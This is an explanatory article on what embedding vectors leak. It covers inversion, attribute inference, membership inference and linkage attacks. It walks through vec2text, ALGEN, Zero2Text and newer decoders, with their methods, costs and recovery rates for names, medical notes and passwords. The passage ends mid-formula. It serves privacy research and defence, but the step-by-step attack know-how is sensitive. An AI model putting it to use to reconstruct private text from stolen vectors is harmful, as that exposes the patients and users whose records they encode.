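# Sending Embeddings Instead of Raw Data: What They Reveal and What Protects Them

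## What an embedding is and what it can leak

An embedding, or embedding vector, is a fixed-length list of numbers that a model, called an encoder, computes from a text, an image or some other record, so that similar records get similar lists. Search engines, recommendation systems and chatbots that answer from a company's own files all use embeddings, and many keep them in a vector database, which finds the entries closest to a query. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader, and organisations often treat them as a safe substitute for the record. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes a common assumption that embeddings are "privacy-preserving by construction" because they capture meaning and discard wording. How well embeddings protect privacy depends on what information they retain and what the recipient can do with them.

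### From a sentence to a list of numbers

*Computing Embeddings*, a guide to Sentence Transformers, an open-source library for running encoders, gives an example in which a small encoder turns three sentences into 384 numbers each. The library then scores every pair for similarity. "The weather is lovely today." and "It's so sunny outside!" score 0.67, although they share almost no words. "He drove to the stadium." scores 0.10 against the first and 0.14 against the second. Such scores are usually the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little to do with each other.

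A typical text encoder first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. Its layers then adjust every token's vector in the light of the others, so that the vector for "lovely" comes to reflect the weather around it. This leaves one vector per token, and the encoder has to reduce them to one for the whole sentence. Often it simply takes the average:

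Φ(x) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the final vectors of the n tokens in the text x. Their average can retain information about word order, even though it has no separate slot for each position, because each token's vector already depends on its neighbours and their positions. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer, 2026) makes this point in a study of encoders for genetic sequences.

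Training teaches an encoder to give similar records nearby vectors. One common method, used in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020), gives the encoder two adjacent sentences from a text, along with several hundred that were not adjacent to them. Training adjusts the encoder until the true neighbour's vector scores higher than the rest. Anything that neighbouring sentences tend to share, including their author, brings their vectors closer together, even if the encoder was not meant to capture it.

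Services use this closeness for search. A vector database compares a query's vector with the stored ones and returns the nearest. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software then passes the matching documents to a language model along with the user's question. When another company hosts the database, the customer can compute the vectors on its own machines and send only those, and the server replies with the position of the best match, as Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) describe in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. In *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, published in The Gradient, Jack Morris, the paper's lead author, imagines an engineer who sets up such a system for documents under a privacy policy. The engineer sees the database fill with random-looking numbers and concludes that no customer text leaves the premises.

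Embeddings are also shared for purposes other than search. Kreuer and colleagues consider two institutions that want to train a model together without exchanging DNA sequences. One computes embeddings of its sequences and sends them, with labels, to the other, which trains on them. Phones and laptops can similarly compute an embedding locally and send it to a provider for further processing.

### What travels in place of the record

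An embedding model usually turns each record into one vector. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small produces 1,536 numbers and Mistral's mistral-embed produces 1,024, whether the input is a five-word sentence or a full page.

Some search systems keep one vector per token, or per patch of an image, instead of averaging them into one. The examples in Sentence Transformers' *Quickstart* turn the question "What is the capital of France?" into 10 vectors of 128 numbers, and a page image into 755 vectors, or 96,640 numbers. These systems match names and exact phrases better because they keep detail that a single vector discards, but an attacker who obtains the vectors gets that detail too.

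Hidden states are the numbers a language model holds for each token between two of its layers. In split inference, the user's device runs the model's first layers and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. A prompt again gives one vector per token, but the vectors are much longer. They have the same width as the model's input vectors, which in the Llama family grows from 2,048 numbers in the 1-billion-parameter model to 16,384 in the 405-billion-parameter model.

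The coordinates of a published plot are at the other extreme. Researchers often use dimensionality reduction methods such as PCA, t-SNE or UMAP to reduce long vectors to two or three coordinates, then draw each record as a dot. Two numbers hold far less information than a thousand, but a dot usually sits among records that resemble it, and anyone who can open the article can see the figure.

### Four kinds of leak

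Inversion means reconstructing all or part of the original record from its embedding. For text, the result may be an unordered set of words or the complete sentence, and the two require different attacks.

Attribute inference means predicting one fact about a record without rebuilding the record. The attacker collects records for which the fact is known, computes their embeddings and trains a classifier on them. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) applies this attack to brain scans. The classifier predicted the recorded sex of patients whose scans it had never seen, with a balanced accuracy of 90.9% on one dataset and 95.5% on another, where guessing would give 50%. Song and Raghunathan used 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author to identify the writer of a sentence among hundreds of authors, and did so 1.5 to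 3 times as well as earlier methods of authorship analysis.

Membership inference means finding out whether a given record or person was in a dataset. This can matter even when the record itself is public, for instance if the dataset consists of patients with one disease. Song and Raghunathan tested whether particular texts had been part of an encoder's training data. They scored the attack by its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so guessing scores 0. Membership inference was the weakest of the leaks in their experiments. The score stayed below 0.1 for single pairs of sentences, but reached 0.3 for whole books where the sentences were made of rare words.

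Linkage means matching a nameless record to a named one in another dataset. Bajar and colleagues compared the embedding of each brain scan with those of all the other scans in its dataset and checked whether the closest one came from the same person. It did in up to 99% of cases on one dataset and, with the riskiest of five encoders, in more than 90% on the other. None of the encoders was trained to identify people. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the datasets covered only 69 and 150 people and every person had at least one other scan in the same dataset. An attacker with a million candidates, or without a scan of the right patient, would do worse. To name the patient, the attacker also needs reference scans with names attached. Bajar and colleagues still conclude that replacing scans with embeddings is not enough to make the data anonymous.

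One leak can also enable another. Kreuer and colleagues first inverted embeddings of 25-letter stretches of DNA, then compared the rebuilt stretches with a panel of candidates that included the right person. When they used 32 locations where people commonly differ, and the attacker knew where each stretch sits in the genome, the attack identified the right person 99% of the time for two of the three encoders.

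### What the recipient can do

The same vector can be nearly harmless or almost as revealing as plain text, depending on who has it. The answers to three questions explain most of the difference.

The intended recipient of an embedding may be a database company, a research partner or the readers of a journal, but others may get it without permission. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) describe an attacker tapping the channel between an AI agent and its database, and a badly configured database exposing its contents. Elaasar and Lopes also point to vectors in a computer's memory and in traffic between a company's own services. In each case, the attacker needs only the encoder's output and doesn't have to break into the encoder.

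An attacker may have black-box or white-box access to the encoder. Black-box access means that the attacker can submit inputs and receive vectors, as any customer of a commercial embedding service can. This is enough to embed millions of public texts and train a model on the results to reconstruct text from vectors. The attacker can also test a guess by embedding it and comparing the result with the stolen vector. White-box access adds the model's weights, which let the attacker calculate how a small change in the input would change the output. Anyone has white-box access to an encoder that its developers have published for download.

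Attackers can use what they already know. A general stock of text helps with inversion, labelled examples help with attribute inference, and a list of candidates helps with linkage. In the DNA study, attackers who had to work out the location of each stretch needed 64 locations for one encoder and 128 for another, whereas 32 had been enough when the locations were known. The two tests also used different scoring rules and candidate panels, so the missing knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

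### Why unreadable numbers are not a one-way function

An embedding gives an attacker more to work with than a cryptographic hash does, though people who trust embeddings may think of the two as similar. Both turn a text into unreadable symbols, but cryptographers design hash functions so that nobody can feasibly recover the text. Changing one letter scrambles the whole hash, so a nearly right guess looks no better than an entirely wrong one. An encoder is designed to place similar texts close together, so an attacker can use the distance between a guess and the target to tell whether a change improved the guess. Encoders also don't come with a formal guarantee of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a released result can depend on any one record. Data holders usually meet that limit by adding random noise, and NIST, the US standards agency, has written guidelines for evaluating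 such guarantees.

An embedding cannot contain more information about a record than the record itself, because no function can add information to its input. It can contain less, and Morris notes in The Gradient that some common operations inside these networks destroy information, for example by setting every negative number to zero. But an embedding can also preserve all the information in a record, as long as no two records produce the same vector. If two records did, no attacker could tell from the vector which was the original. Morris reports that his experiments never found such a collision. Kreuer and colleagues found none among 2,000 DNA sequences of 100 letters, though a sample of that size cannot rule collisions out. Theorists have begun to analyse the conditions under which language models avoid collisions altogether.

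A short calculation shows how much room there is. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and a choice among V possibilities takes at most log₂ V bits. For a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens that is 15 bits. A text of 32 tokens, or around 25 words, therefore needs at most

32 × 15 = 480 bits,

while an embedding of 768 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has room for

768 × 32 = 24,576 bits.

That is about 51 times as much as the text requires. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general ceiling. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can specify at most

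L = d × b / log₂ V

tokens. For the 768 numbers above this comes to roughly 1,640 tokens, or two to three pages.

Capacity shows only that recovery is possible. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much of that capacity a language model can use in practice. They froze the model and adjusted one input vector per text until the model could reproduce the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for up to 1,568 tokens, at 99% accuracy when the model predicted each token from the correct preceding text. The formula allows about 3,860 tokens for a vector of that size at 16 bits per number. With random words instead of prose, the limit dropped to 792 tokens because the model could no longer use its knowledge of English to fill in part of the text.

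Those vectors were made only to store a text. An ordinary encoder learns to place similar records together, which doesn't require preserving every word. In DNA, for example, each letter takes two bits, so 100 letters need only 200 bits, a tiny fraction of what the vectors could hold. Yet when Kreuer and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild DNA sequences from their embeddings, the similarity of its output to the originals fell from 0.98 at 10 letters to 0.68 at 100 for one encoder, on a scale where 1 means identical. For another encoder, DNABERT-2, it never rose above 0.56. The missing information may be gone from the embeddings, or it may be there in a form that this particular decoder could not read.

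Early work on text faced the same uncertainty. Trying every possible sentence is impractical because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so in 2020 Song and Raghunathan looked for shortcuts. They embedded 100,000 sentences from books with four encoders and tried to recover the words, ignoring their order. With white-box access, they first searched for an input whose embedding matched the target. This recovered more than half of the words from a small encoder's embeddings, but fewer than one in a hundred from those of BERT, a much deeper language model.

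The failure of that search was poor evidence of what BERT's vectors contained. When the researchers first translated each vector back into an estimate of the model's lowest layer and searched from there, they recovered about half of the words. A black-box attack did better. It needed only pairs of sentences and embeddings to train a small network to predict the words one after another. Its F1 score, which combines the share of recovered words that were right with the share of true words it found, ranged from 55% to 74% across the four encoders. Training the network on Wikipedia instead of books lowered the score by only a few points, so the attacker did not need text of the same kind as the victim's.

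The researchers also tried a defence that trains the encoder on its task while penalising it whenever a simulated attacker succeeds in reading its output. This reduced inversion by about 30% and author identification by about 80%, but made the embeddings slightly less useful. Words are harder to remove than authorship, presumably because the meaning the vectors need to carry depends on them. Song and Raghunathan left recovering whole sentences in their original order as an open problem. Three years later, Morris and colleagues solved it for short texts with an attack called vec2text.

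## Short texts stored as single vectors

Many companies store one vector for each short text they hold, such as a support message, a search query or a line from a patient's notes, and compute those vectors with a well-known encoder. Vec2text applies when someone obtains the vectors without the texts. In 2023 Morris and colleagues assumed that this attacker knows which encoder the company used and has black-box access to it.

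### How vec2text rebuilds a text

Because collisions are so rare, a guess that produces the stolen vector is almost certainly the original text. Recovering the text becomes a search for the text x whose vector lies closest to the stolen vector e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here φ is the encoder and cos is the cosine similarity. Instead of trying every sentence, vec2text uses two language models, an inverter and a corrector, to propose candidates that are likely to be close.

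The inverter writes a first guess from the vector alone. Both models start from T5-base, an older Google language model with about 220 million parameters. T5 takes one vector per token as input, but the attacker has only a single vector, and its size differs from that of T5's input vectors. A small extra network turns the stolen vector into 16 vectors of the right size, which take the place of 16 tokens. The researchers trained the inverter to reproduce millions of known texts from their vectors.

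The corrector then improves the guess. Vec2text submits the guess to the encoder, gets back its vector ê, and gives the corrector this input:

[ E₁(e) ; E₂(ê) ; E₃(e − ê) ; w₁ … wₙ ]

E₁, E₂ and E₃ are small networks that each turn one vector into 16 vectors, and w₁ to wₙ are the tokens of the guess. A guess of 32 tokens therefore gives an input of 3 × 16 + 32 = 80 positions. The term e − ê matters most because it gives the direction of the guess's error. The corrector writes a new guess, vec2text embeds it, and the cycle repeats. To train the corrector, the researchers ran the inverter on the training texts and taught the corrector to turn each flawed guess into the true text. Training covered only one correction per text, but an attack can run dozens in a row.

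One of the researchers' examples is a Wikipedia sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name and country but said he was born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. Its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the target. The second guess had the right year and both professions but still the wrong day and town. The third was correct except for one missing comma, and the fourth was identical to the original.

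The simplest form of the attack keeps one guess at a time. A more thorough form, sequence-level beam search, keeps several. With a beam of eight, the widest the researchers used, the corrector rewrites each of eight guesses in eight ways, and vec2text keeps the eight candidates whose vectors lie closest to the target. This produces up to 64 candidates per round, or 3,200 over 50 rounds. OpenAI's encoder cost $0.0001 per 1,000 tokens in 2023, so embedding 3,200 candidates of 32 tokens each cost about one cent.

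The training data were also cheap. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding 5 million documents of 70 tokens at $35. For their attack on GTR-base, an openly available encoder, they used 5 million Wikipedia passages, each cut to 32 tokens. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, they used MS MARCO, a collection of web passages for testing search engines, and trained one attack on texts of up to 32 tokens and another on texts of up to 128. Training the slowest attack took about two days on four graphics processors (GPUs).

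### What exact match and BLEU measure

Exact match is the share of texts that an attack recovers word for word, so one misplaced comma counts as a failure.

BLEU gives partial credit. Researchers developed it to compare machine translations with human ones, and it counts how many runs of one, two, three and four words in the guess also occur in the original:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the guess that match the original, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that match, and so on up to four. B lowers the score of guesses shorter than the original. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so a guess identical to the original scores 100.

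Both scores can miss whether a guess has the facts right, as an invented example shows. Suppose the original is "Anna Keller starts chemotherapy on Monday at the Leeds clinic". One attack returns "On Monday Anna Keller starts chemotherapy at the Leeds clinic", and another returns the original sentence with "Anna Keller" changed to "Anna Jones". Neither guess is an exact match. The first keeps every fact and matches all ten words (ignoring capitals), 7 of 9 two-word runs, 4 of 8 three-word runs and 2 of 7 four-word runs, which gives a BLEU of 58. The second identifies the wrong patient, but its BLEU is 78 because changing the surname breaks fewer runs than moving "on Monday".

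### What the 2023 attack recovered

The table gives Morris and colleagues' 2023 results on texts of the same kind as the training texts. Each cell shows BLEU, then exact match in percent.

| Stage of the attack | GTR-base, 32 tokens | OpenAI ada-002, 32 tokens | OpenAI ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 31.9 / 0.0 | 26.2 / 0.0 | 17.0 / 0.6 |
| 1 correction | 50.7 / 0.0 | 44.1 / 5.2 | 29.9 / 1.4 |
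| 20 corrections | 83.9 / 40.2 | 61.9 / 15.0 | 43.1 / 3.2 |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 / 40.6 | 62.3 / 14.8 | 44.4 / 3.4 |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 97.3 / 92.0 | 83.4 / 60.9 | 55.0 / 8.0 |

The often-quoted 92% (bottom left entry) is for 32-token Wikipedia passages, one encoder and the most thorough search. The same search recovered 61% of 32-token web passages embedded with OpenAI's encoder, and 8% of those about 81 tokens long.

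Most of the attack's accuracy comes from the correction loop. In a separate comparison without beam search, the researchers trained a corrector that never received the vector of its own guess. After 50 rounds it recovered 4.2% of the texts exactly, against 52.0% for the normal corrector. The first guess matters much less. When the researchers replaced it with random tokens, the attack still recovered 50% of the texts within 20 rounds, almost as many as when it started from the inverter's guess.

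Other kinds of text were harder to recover unless they were very short. The researchers tried the attack on 15 collections from a standard search benchmark. It exactly recovered 66% of the questions from Quora, which average about 16 tokens.

The researchers also tested Vec2text on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Its publishers had removed the patients' names, so the researchers used a version in which others had inserted fake ones. They selected notes with at least one name, cut them to 32 tokens and embedded them with GTR-base. Vec2text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, with a BLEU of 55.6, but it recovered 94% of first names, 95% of last names and 89% of full names. Its first guess alone contained only 11% of the full names.

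The errors in the other notes were often small. In one note, the attack reconstructed "Rhona Arntson" as "Rhona Arpson" but still recovered the fact that an infant was on a breathing tube. It recovered common hospital words such as "arrived" and "transferred" best, and specific medical terms such as "hypoxic" worst. In this test, it recovered the patient's identity more reliably than the finer clinical details. The attack was trained on Wikipedia, and an attacker with many similar notes could probably do better.

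### The 2025 reproduction: length and passwords

Two years later, Seputis, Li and colleagues (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025) repeated the main experiments using the attack models that Morris and colleagues had published, rather than training their own. Their work therefore shows that the published models perform as reported, but not that newly trained models would perform equally well.

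Seputis and colleagues reproduced the main results. The attack exactly recovered 94.0% of 32-token Wikipedia passages, slightly more than in 2023. From OpenAI vectors of passages of about 81 tokens, it recovered 8.1%, against 8.0% in the original. The 32-token result for OpenAI's encoder did not hold up, because Morris and colleagues never published the attack model they had trained for that length. Seputis and colleagues had to use the model for texts of up to 128 tokens, which exactly recovered 4.8% of the 32-token passages, against 60.9% in the original.

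Because of that mismatch, they tested how length affects the attack. On MS MARCO, each attack model did best at the longest length it had trained on, 32 tokens for one and 128 for the other. The 128-token model did badly on passages cut to 32 tokens, and the researchers had no clear explanation. The cut may have been the problem, since a passage that stops mid-sentence is unlike most of the model's training texts. The same model did very well on Quora questions, which are even shorter but complete.

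On collections unlike the training data, recovery fell steeply with length. The table sets the BLEU scores from 2023 beside those from the reproduction.

| Collection | Average tokens | Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Seputis and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 15.7 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Tweets (Signal1M) | 23.7 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 72.1 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-related passages (Climate-Fever) | 73.4 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
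| Wikipedia passages (Natural Questions) | 94.7 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| News (Robust04) | 127.3 | 15.5 | 14.8 |
| Biomedical abstracts (BioASQ) | 127.4 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| News (TREC-News) | 128.0 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

The third row stands out because the attack trained on MS MARCO, which is in the table for comparison. Some of the decline in the other rows may also come from subject matter, because the longest texts are news and biomedical writing. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree in places because the original authors used other versions of their model. Seputis and colleagues also found that some of the 2023 scores were based on as few as 90 texts, whereas they used 200 throughout.

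Exact match would fall with length even if an attack recovered every token equally well. An attack that gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, recovers a 32-token text exactly in 0.99³² ≈ 72% of cases and a 128-token text in 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 28%. BLEU is less affected by length, so its drop from 95 to below 10 shows that the attack was losing most of the wording.

Seputis and colleagues tested vec2text on passwords, which have little meaning to help the attack. They embedded 1,000 easy, 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard passwords from a 2015 leak at the web host 000Webhost. The attack on OpenAI's encoder recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "sandy13", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. The attack on GTR-base recovered none. Neither attack had been trained on passwords. The researchers embedded each password by itself, and one inside a longer message may be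 harder to recover. But an attacker who suspects that a vector holds a password can more simply embed a list of common passwords and look for an identical vector, without using vec2text.

### Commercial encoders in 2026

In a 2026 paper, Elaasar and Lopes applied the same method to two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and kept GTR-base for comparison. They trained a new inverter and corrector for each encoder on about 8.8 million MS MARCO passages of up to 128 tokens.

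They then tested each attack on five categories of English text, with 800 samples in each. Every sample was 60 to 80 characters long, so that differences in length would not distort the comparison. The general instructions came from a public collection of requests that people had typed into a chatbot. A language model reworded each of these, keeping its meaning, to produce the paraphrased instructions. The health-related instructions came from the same collection and contained a word such as "symptom" or "vaccine". The other two categories were sentences from Wikipedia and short pieces of program code. The attack made at most five corrections, without beam search. The table shows the percentage of exact matches, ignoring capitalization and whitespace.

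| Category | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Code snippets | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

OpenAI's newer encoder leaked the most in every category, and the old one leaked the least. The newer encoder also has the longest vectors, with 1,536 numbers against 768 for GTR-base, but the encoders differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that length is the cause. Health questions probably scored highest because many follow a pattern, such as "What are the symptoms of...", though the researchers did not test this. Exact match fell for all three encoders on paraphrases of the general instructions, which kept the meaning but had less predictable wording.

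Code was the hardest to recover. One reconstruction of a short function for adding two numbers renamed its inputs and lost the addition. A reader could probably still tell that the original was a small function, but the code would not run.

An attacker has to train the inverter and corrector only once per encoder. On five GPUs, this took about 32 hours for GTR-base and about 61 for each of the two commercial encoders, or roughly 770 GPU-hours in total. Inverting 800 OpenAI vectors then took one GPU about 55 minutes, or four seconds per text. At that speed, one GPU would need almost seven weeks to invert a stolen database of a million vectors, so an attacker with modest equipment would have to choose which records to invert or settle for fewer corrections.

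Elaasar and Lopes note limits to these results. They tried one attack and trained it once per encoder, so another run might change the ranking. With 800 samples, chance alone can shift a figure like 47.4% by about 3.5 points either way. They did not test the attack with no vector or the wrong one, so it is unclear how much of the recovered text came from the language model's own knowledge of common sentences. A model that extracted only "diabetes" and "symptoms" from the vector might still complete a stock question correctly. The health-related texts were chatbot requests, not patient notes, and the researchers did not count how many names, numbers or other sensitive facts the attack recovered.

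Their attack also used only five corrections without beam search, whereas the 92% result from 2023 took 50 rounds with beam search. The exact-match rates therefore reflect a moderate effort, and a more patient attacker would probably recover more.

### Why a failed match is not protection

The hospital notes show most clearly that exact match can understate how much private information an embedding reveals. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered the patient's full name in 89% of cases.

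A reworded reconstruction can also reveal private information. Texts with the same meaning have nearby vectors, so an attack can often recover the meaning before the exact words. In one illustration from Elaasar and Lopes, an attack reconstructed a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults as a question about its symptoms and treatment. This counted as a failure under the exact-match rule, and the reconstruction left out the reference to adults. But if the vector belongs to a known user, the attacker now knows that this person asked about type 2 diabetes, which is usually the part worth protecting. A nearly correct name can also be enough to identify someone, since "Rhona Arpson" would match only one person on most ward lists.

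Exact match is a reasonable measure of harm for passwords and account numbers, because one wrong character makes them useless as they stand, although a near miss can narrow the guesses. It is a poor measure for a diagnosis, a complaint or a plan to change jobs, because a paraphrase can still reveal the sensitive information.

Similarity scores have the opposite weakness and can make an attack look better than it is. Elaasar and Lopes also reported BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts in context and gives 100 when they are identical. Their average scores for reconstructed prose were all between 87 and 98. Even with averages this high, any particular reconstruction may contain a wrong name, date or dose. An attacker cannot be sure from reading it which details are real, but can embed it and see how closely it matches the stolen vector.

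A better measure counts the sensitive facts that the attacker recovers. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) marks the sensitive words in each text and calculates the share that reappear in the attacker's reconstruction, a score called leakage. This would count names recovered from the hospital notes even if the rest of the sentence were garbled. It can still miss a leak that uses different words, for instance if the original mentions "diabetes" and the reconstruction mentions "insulin treatment". A thorough test would need a person or a language model to check whether each fact survived in any form.

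A low score may reflect the attack's weakness more than how little the vector reveals, as with Song and Raghunathan's first search of BERT's vectors. Morris and colleagues tested two older attacks and vec2text on the same GTR-base vectors. The older attacks recovered no text exactly and had BLEU scores of 1 or less, while vec2text recovered 41% of texts exactly without beam search and 92% with it. The gap between 61% and 5% for 32-token texts from OpenAI's encoder also came from using a different attack model. Adding noise to vectors or rounding them lowered vec2text's scores in both the 2023 and the 2025 study, but neither study retrained the attack on the altered vectors.

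This matters particularly for stolen data, because someone who copies a database today can run a better attack on it next year, and the company cannot change the copied vectors.

### Newer decoders and longer passages

Two designs published in early 2026 replace vec2text's loop of guessing and checking. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) uses a model that fills in blanks. During training, the model receives each text's vector along with the text, with some tokens hidden, and learns to predict the hidden tokens. In an attack, it starts with every token hidden, fills in all positions at once, and refines them over about eight passes. The stolen vector adjusts the calculations in every layer of the model, so it influences each prediction. The attack is much faster than vec2text, and the attacker needs the encoder only to prepare the training data.

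The main reported result was that the model predicted 81.3% of tokens correctly on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding, an open encoder. The paper states that this was measured on the training data and shouldn't count as test performance, but Xiao's announcement left out that warning. All the texts were 32 tokens long, so even at that rate about six tokens per text would be wrong. The best exact-match rate was 13.1%. A version of the model without the vector got only 2.1% of tokens right, so the vector clearly contributed something. Xiao attributes the gap with vec2text to the lack of any check on the output, which fits the 2023 finding that a corrector without feedback barely improves. Xiao leaves longer texts to future work.

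The other design handles longer passages but loses their exact wording. Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, taught a general chatbot model, Llama-3.1-8B, to read vectors as part of its prompt. A small network converts a vector into the form the model uses for a word, and the user can then ask for the text behind it. They trained the model on about 190,000 clinical trial abstracts, which averaged 304 tokens, more than twice as long as the longest texts in the vec2text studies.

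The researchers scored each reconstruction by embedding it and calculating its cosine similarity to the original's vector. The best versions of ctELM scored 0.87 on average. The published vec2text model scored 0.70, and 0.77 after further training on the same abstracts. Vec2text reached 0.82 when given a separate vector for each section of the abstract, which an attacker with a single vector wouldn't have. These scores show that the reconstruction is about the same kind of trial, but not whether it has the right number of patients or the right result, and the researchers did not report how often a reconstruction matched the original exactly. The comparison favours ctELM because its language model is far larger than the T5-base model that vec2text uses.

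One of their experiments shows why fluent output should be treated with caution. They averaged the vectors of pairs of trials, so the results matched no real abstract, and used ctELM to generate text from them. Two medical experts, both among the paper's authors, then tried to tell these invented abstracts from real ones and picked the wrong one 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Since the model can write a convincing abstract for a trial that doesn't exist, it can also fill gaps in the reconstruction of a real abstract with convincing but invented details.

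The design still makes a new kind of attack easy, because an attacker who wants one fact could ask for it directly without recovering the full text. The same model can summarise the abstract behind a vector in plain language, write only its results section, or list what two abstracts have in common. So far the researchers have shown this only for clinical trial abstracts, and they expect to need a new model for each kind of document.

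A third experiment showed the same pattern with shorter texts. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild a text from a language model's vector for the text's last token. This is not quite the same as an ordinary embedding, but some newer encoders use this vector as their embedding. With 16-token texts, the decoder recovered about half the words, and a language model rated the match in topic between 0.78 and 0.91 out of 1. With longer texts, the decoder recovered a smaller share of the words but still kept most of the meaning.

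None of these decoders recovered a long passage word for word. Vector size is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Kuratov and colleagues had already stored more than 1,500 tokens in one vector by adjusting it for that purpose. Mezentsev and Oseledets, in *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, got a language model to produce hundreds of correct tokens in a single step from two such vectors. Ordinary encoders don't adjust vectors this way. The published attacks are therefore much less likely to recover the exact text if a company stores one vector per paragraph or page instead of one per sentence. They can still reveal what the paragraph is about, and may also reveal names or other distinctive details.

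## Stolen vectors when the attacker lacks the original encoder

Vec2text uses the victim's encoder to compute vectors for millions of training texts and then to check every guess. Someone who copies a vector database may not have access to that encoder. The company may have trained a private encoder, the provider may have closed the attacker's account, or the attacker may not know which encoder produced the vectors. Since 2024, researchers have published attacks that need much less access.

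### When the text is in the same database

If a stolen vector database also holds the original passages, the thief can read them without any of these attacks. Retrieval-augmented generation needs both the passages and their vectors, and the simplest design stores them together. One example is AnythingLLM, an open-source program for asking questions about one's own documents. By default, it stores the documents in a vector database called LanceDB, and each search returns the passages themselves (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026, *Embedding Inference Attack*).

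Inversion matters when a thief gets the vectors without the text, for instance from a hosting company that receives only vectors. Researchers have so far simulated such thefts. Chen and colleagues, for example, ran their ALGEN attack on vectors they had computed from public text.

### Translating between encoders

Two encoders can give the same sentence completely different vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, compared the vectors that pairs of encoders built on different base models gave the same texts. The average cosine similarity was between −0.03 and 0.04, where 1 would mean the vectors pointed the same way. Encoders agree much more on how texts relate to each other. If one places an invoice near a payment reminder and far from a recipe, others probably will too. Two encoders' vectors are like two maps of one town drawn with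 north in different directions, which match once one is turned.

A thief who finds the right turn can translate the stolen vectors into the space of an encoder they control and then use any attack built for that encoder. ALGEN does this with a single matrix. Suppose the attacker knows b texts and their vectors from the victim's encoder. The attacker embeds the same texts with their own encoder and looks for a matrix W that turns one set of vectors into the other:

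E_V W ≈ E_A

Each row of E_V is the victim's vector for one text, and the same row of E_A is the attacker's. No W fits every pair perfectly, so the attacker chooses the one with the smallest total squared error. Its formula is

W = (E_Vᵀ E_V)⁻¹ E_Vᵀ E_A

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns and ⁻¹ means its inverse.

An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how this works. The attacker knows three texts:

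| Known text | Victim's vector | Attacker's vector | Victim's vector after W |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The invoice is overdue" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.1) |
| "The patient is recovering" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0.1) |
| "The patient's invoice is overdue" | (1, 1) | (−1, 1.3) | (−1, 1.2) |

The formula gives a W whose rows are (0, 1.1) and (−1, 0.1). This is close to a quarter turn, and its translations of the three known vectors are each off by 0.1. If the attacker finds the vector (2, 1) in the stolen database, W translates it to 2 × (0, 1.1) + 1 × (−1, 0.1) = (−1, 2.3). A decoder for the attacker's own encoder would turn that into a text mostly about an unpaid bill and partly about a patient.

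### Queries but no training set: Zero2Text

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, consider an attacker who can still query the victim's encoder but has no collection of texts and vectors to train on. Zero2Text trains nothing in advance. It writes the hidden text one token at a time, with an ordinary language model suggesting what could come next and the stolen vector deciding between the suggestions. Each round has four steps:

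1. The language model, Qwen3-0.6B, proposes 1,000 next tokens. A filter removes near-duplicates so that the proposals cover different meanings.
2. The attacker's own encoder embeds the text so far with each proposed token added, and a matrix W translates the results into the victim's space. This is the opposite direction from ALGEN.
3. The attacker sends the most promising candidates to the victim's encoder and receives their true vectors. The starting quota of 50 candidates shrinks by a fifth every round.
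4. The attacker refits W to all the pairs collected so far, scores every candidate again and keeps the ten best texts for the next round.

The refitting uses ridge regression, a variant of least squares:

W = (Eᵀ E + λI)⁻¹ Eᵀ Ẽ

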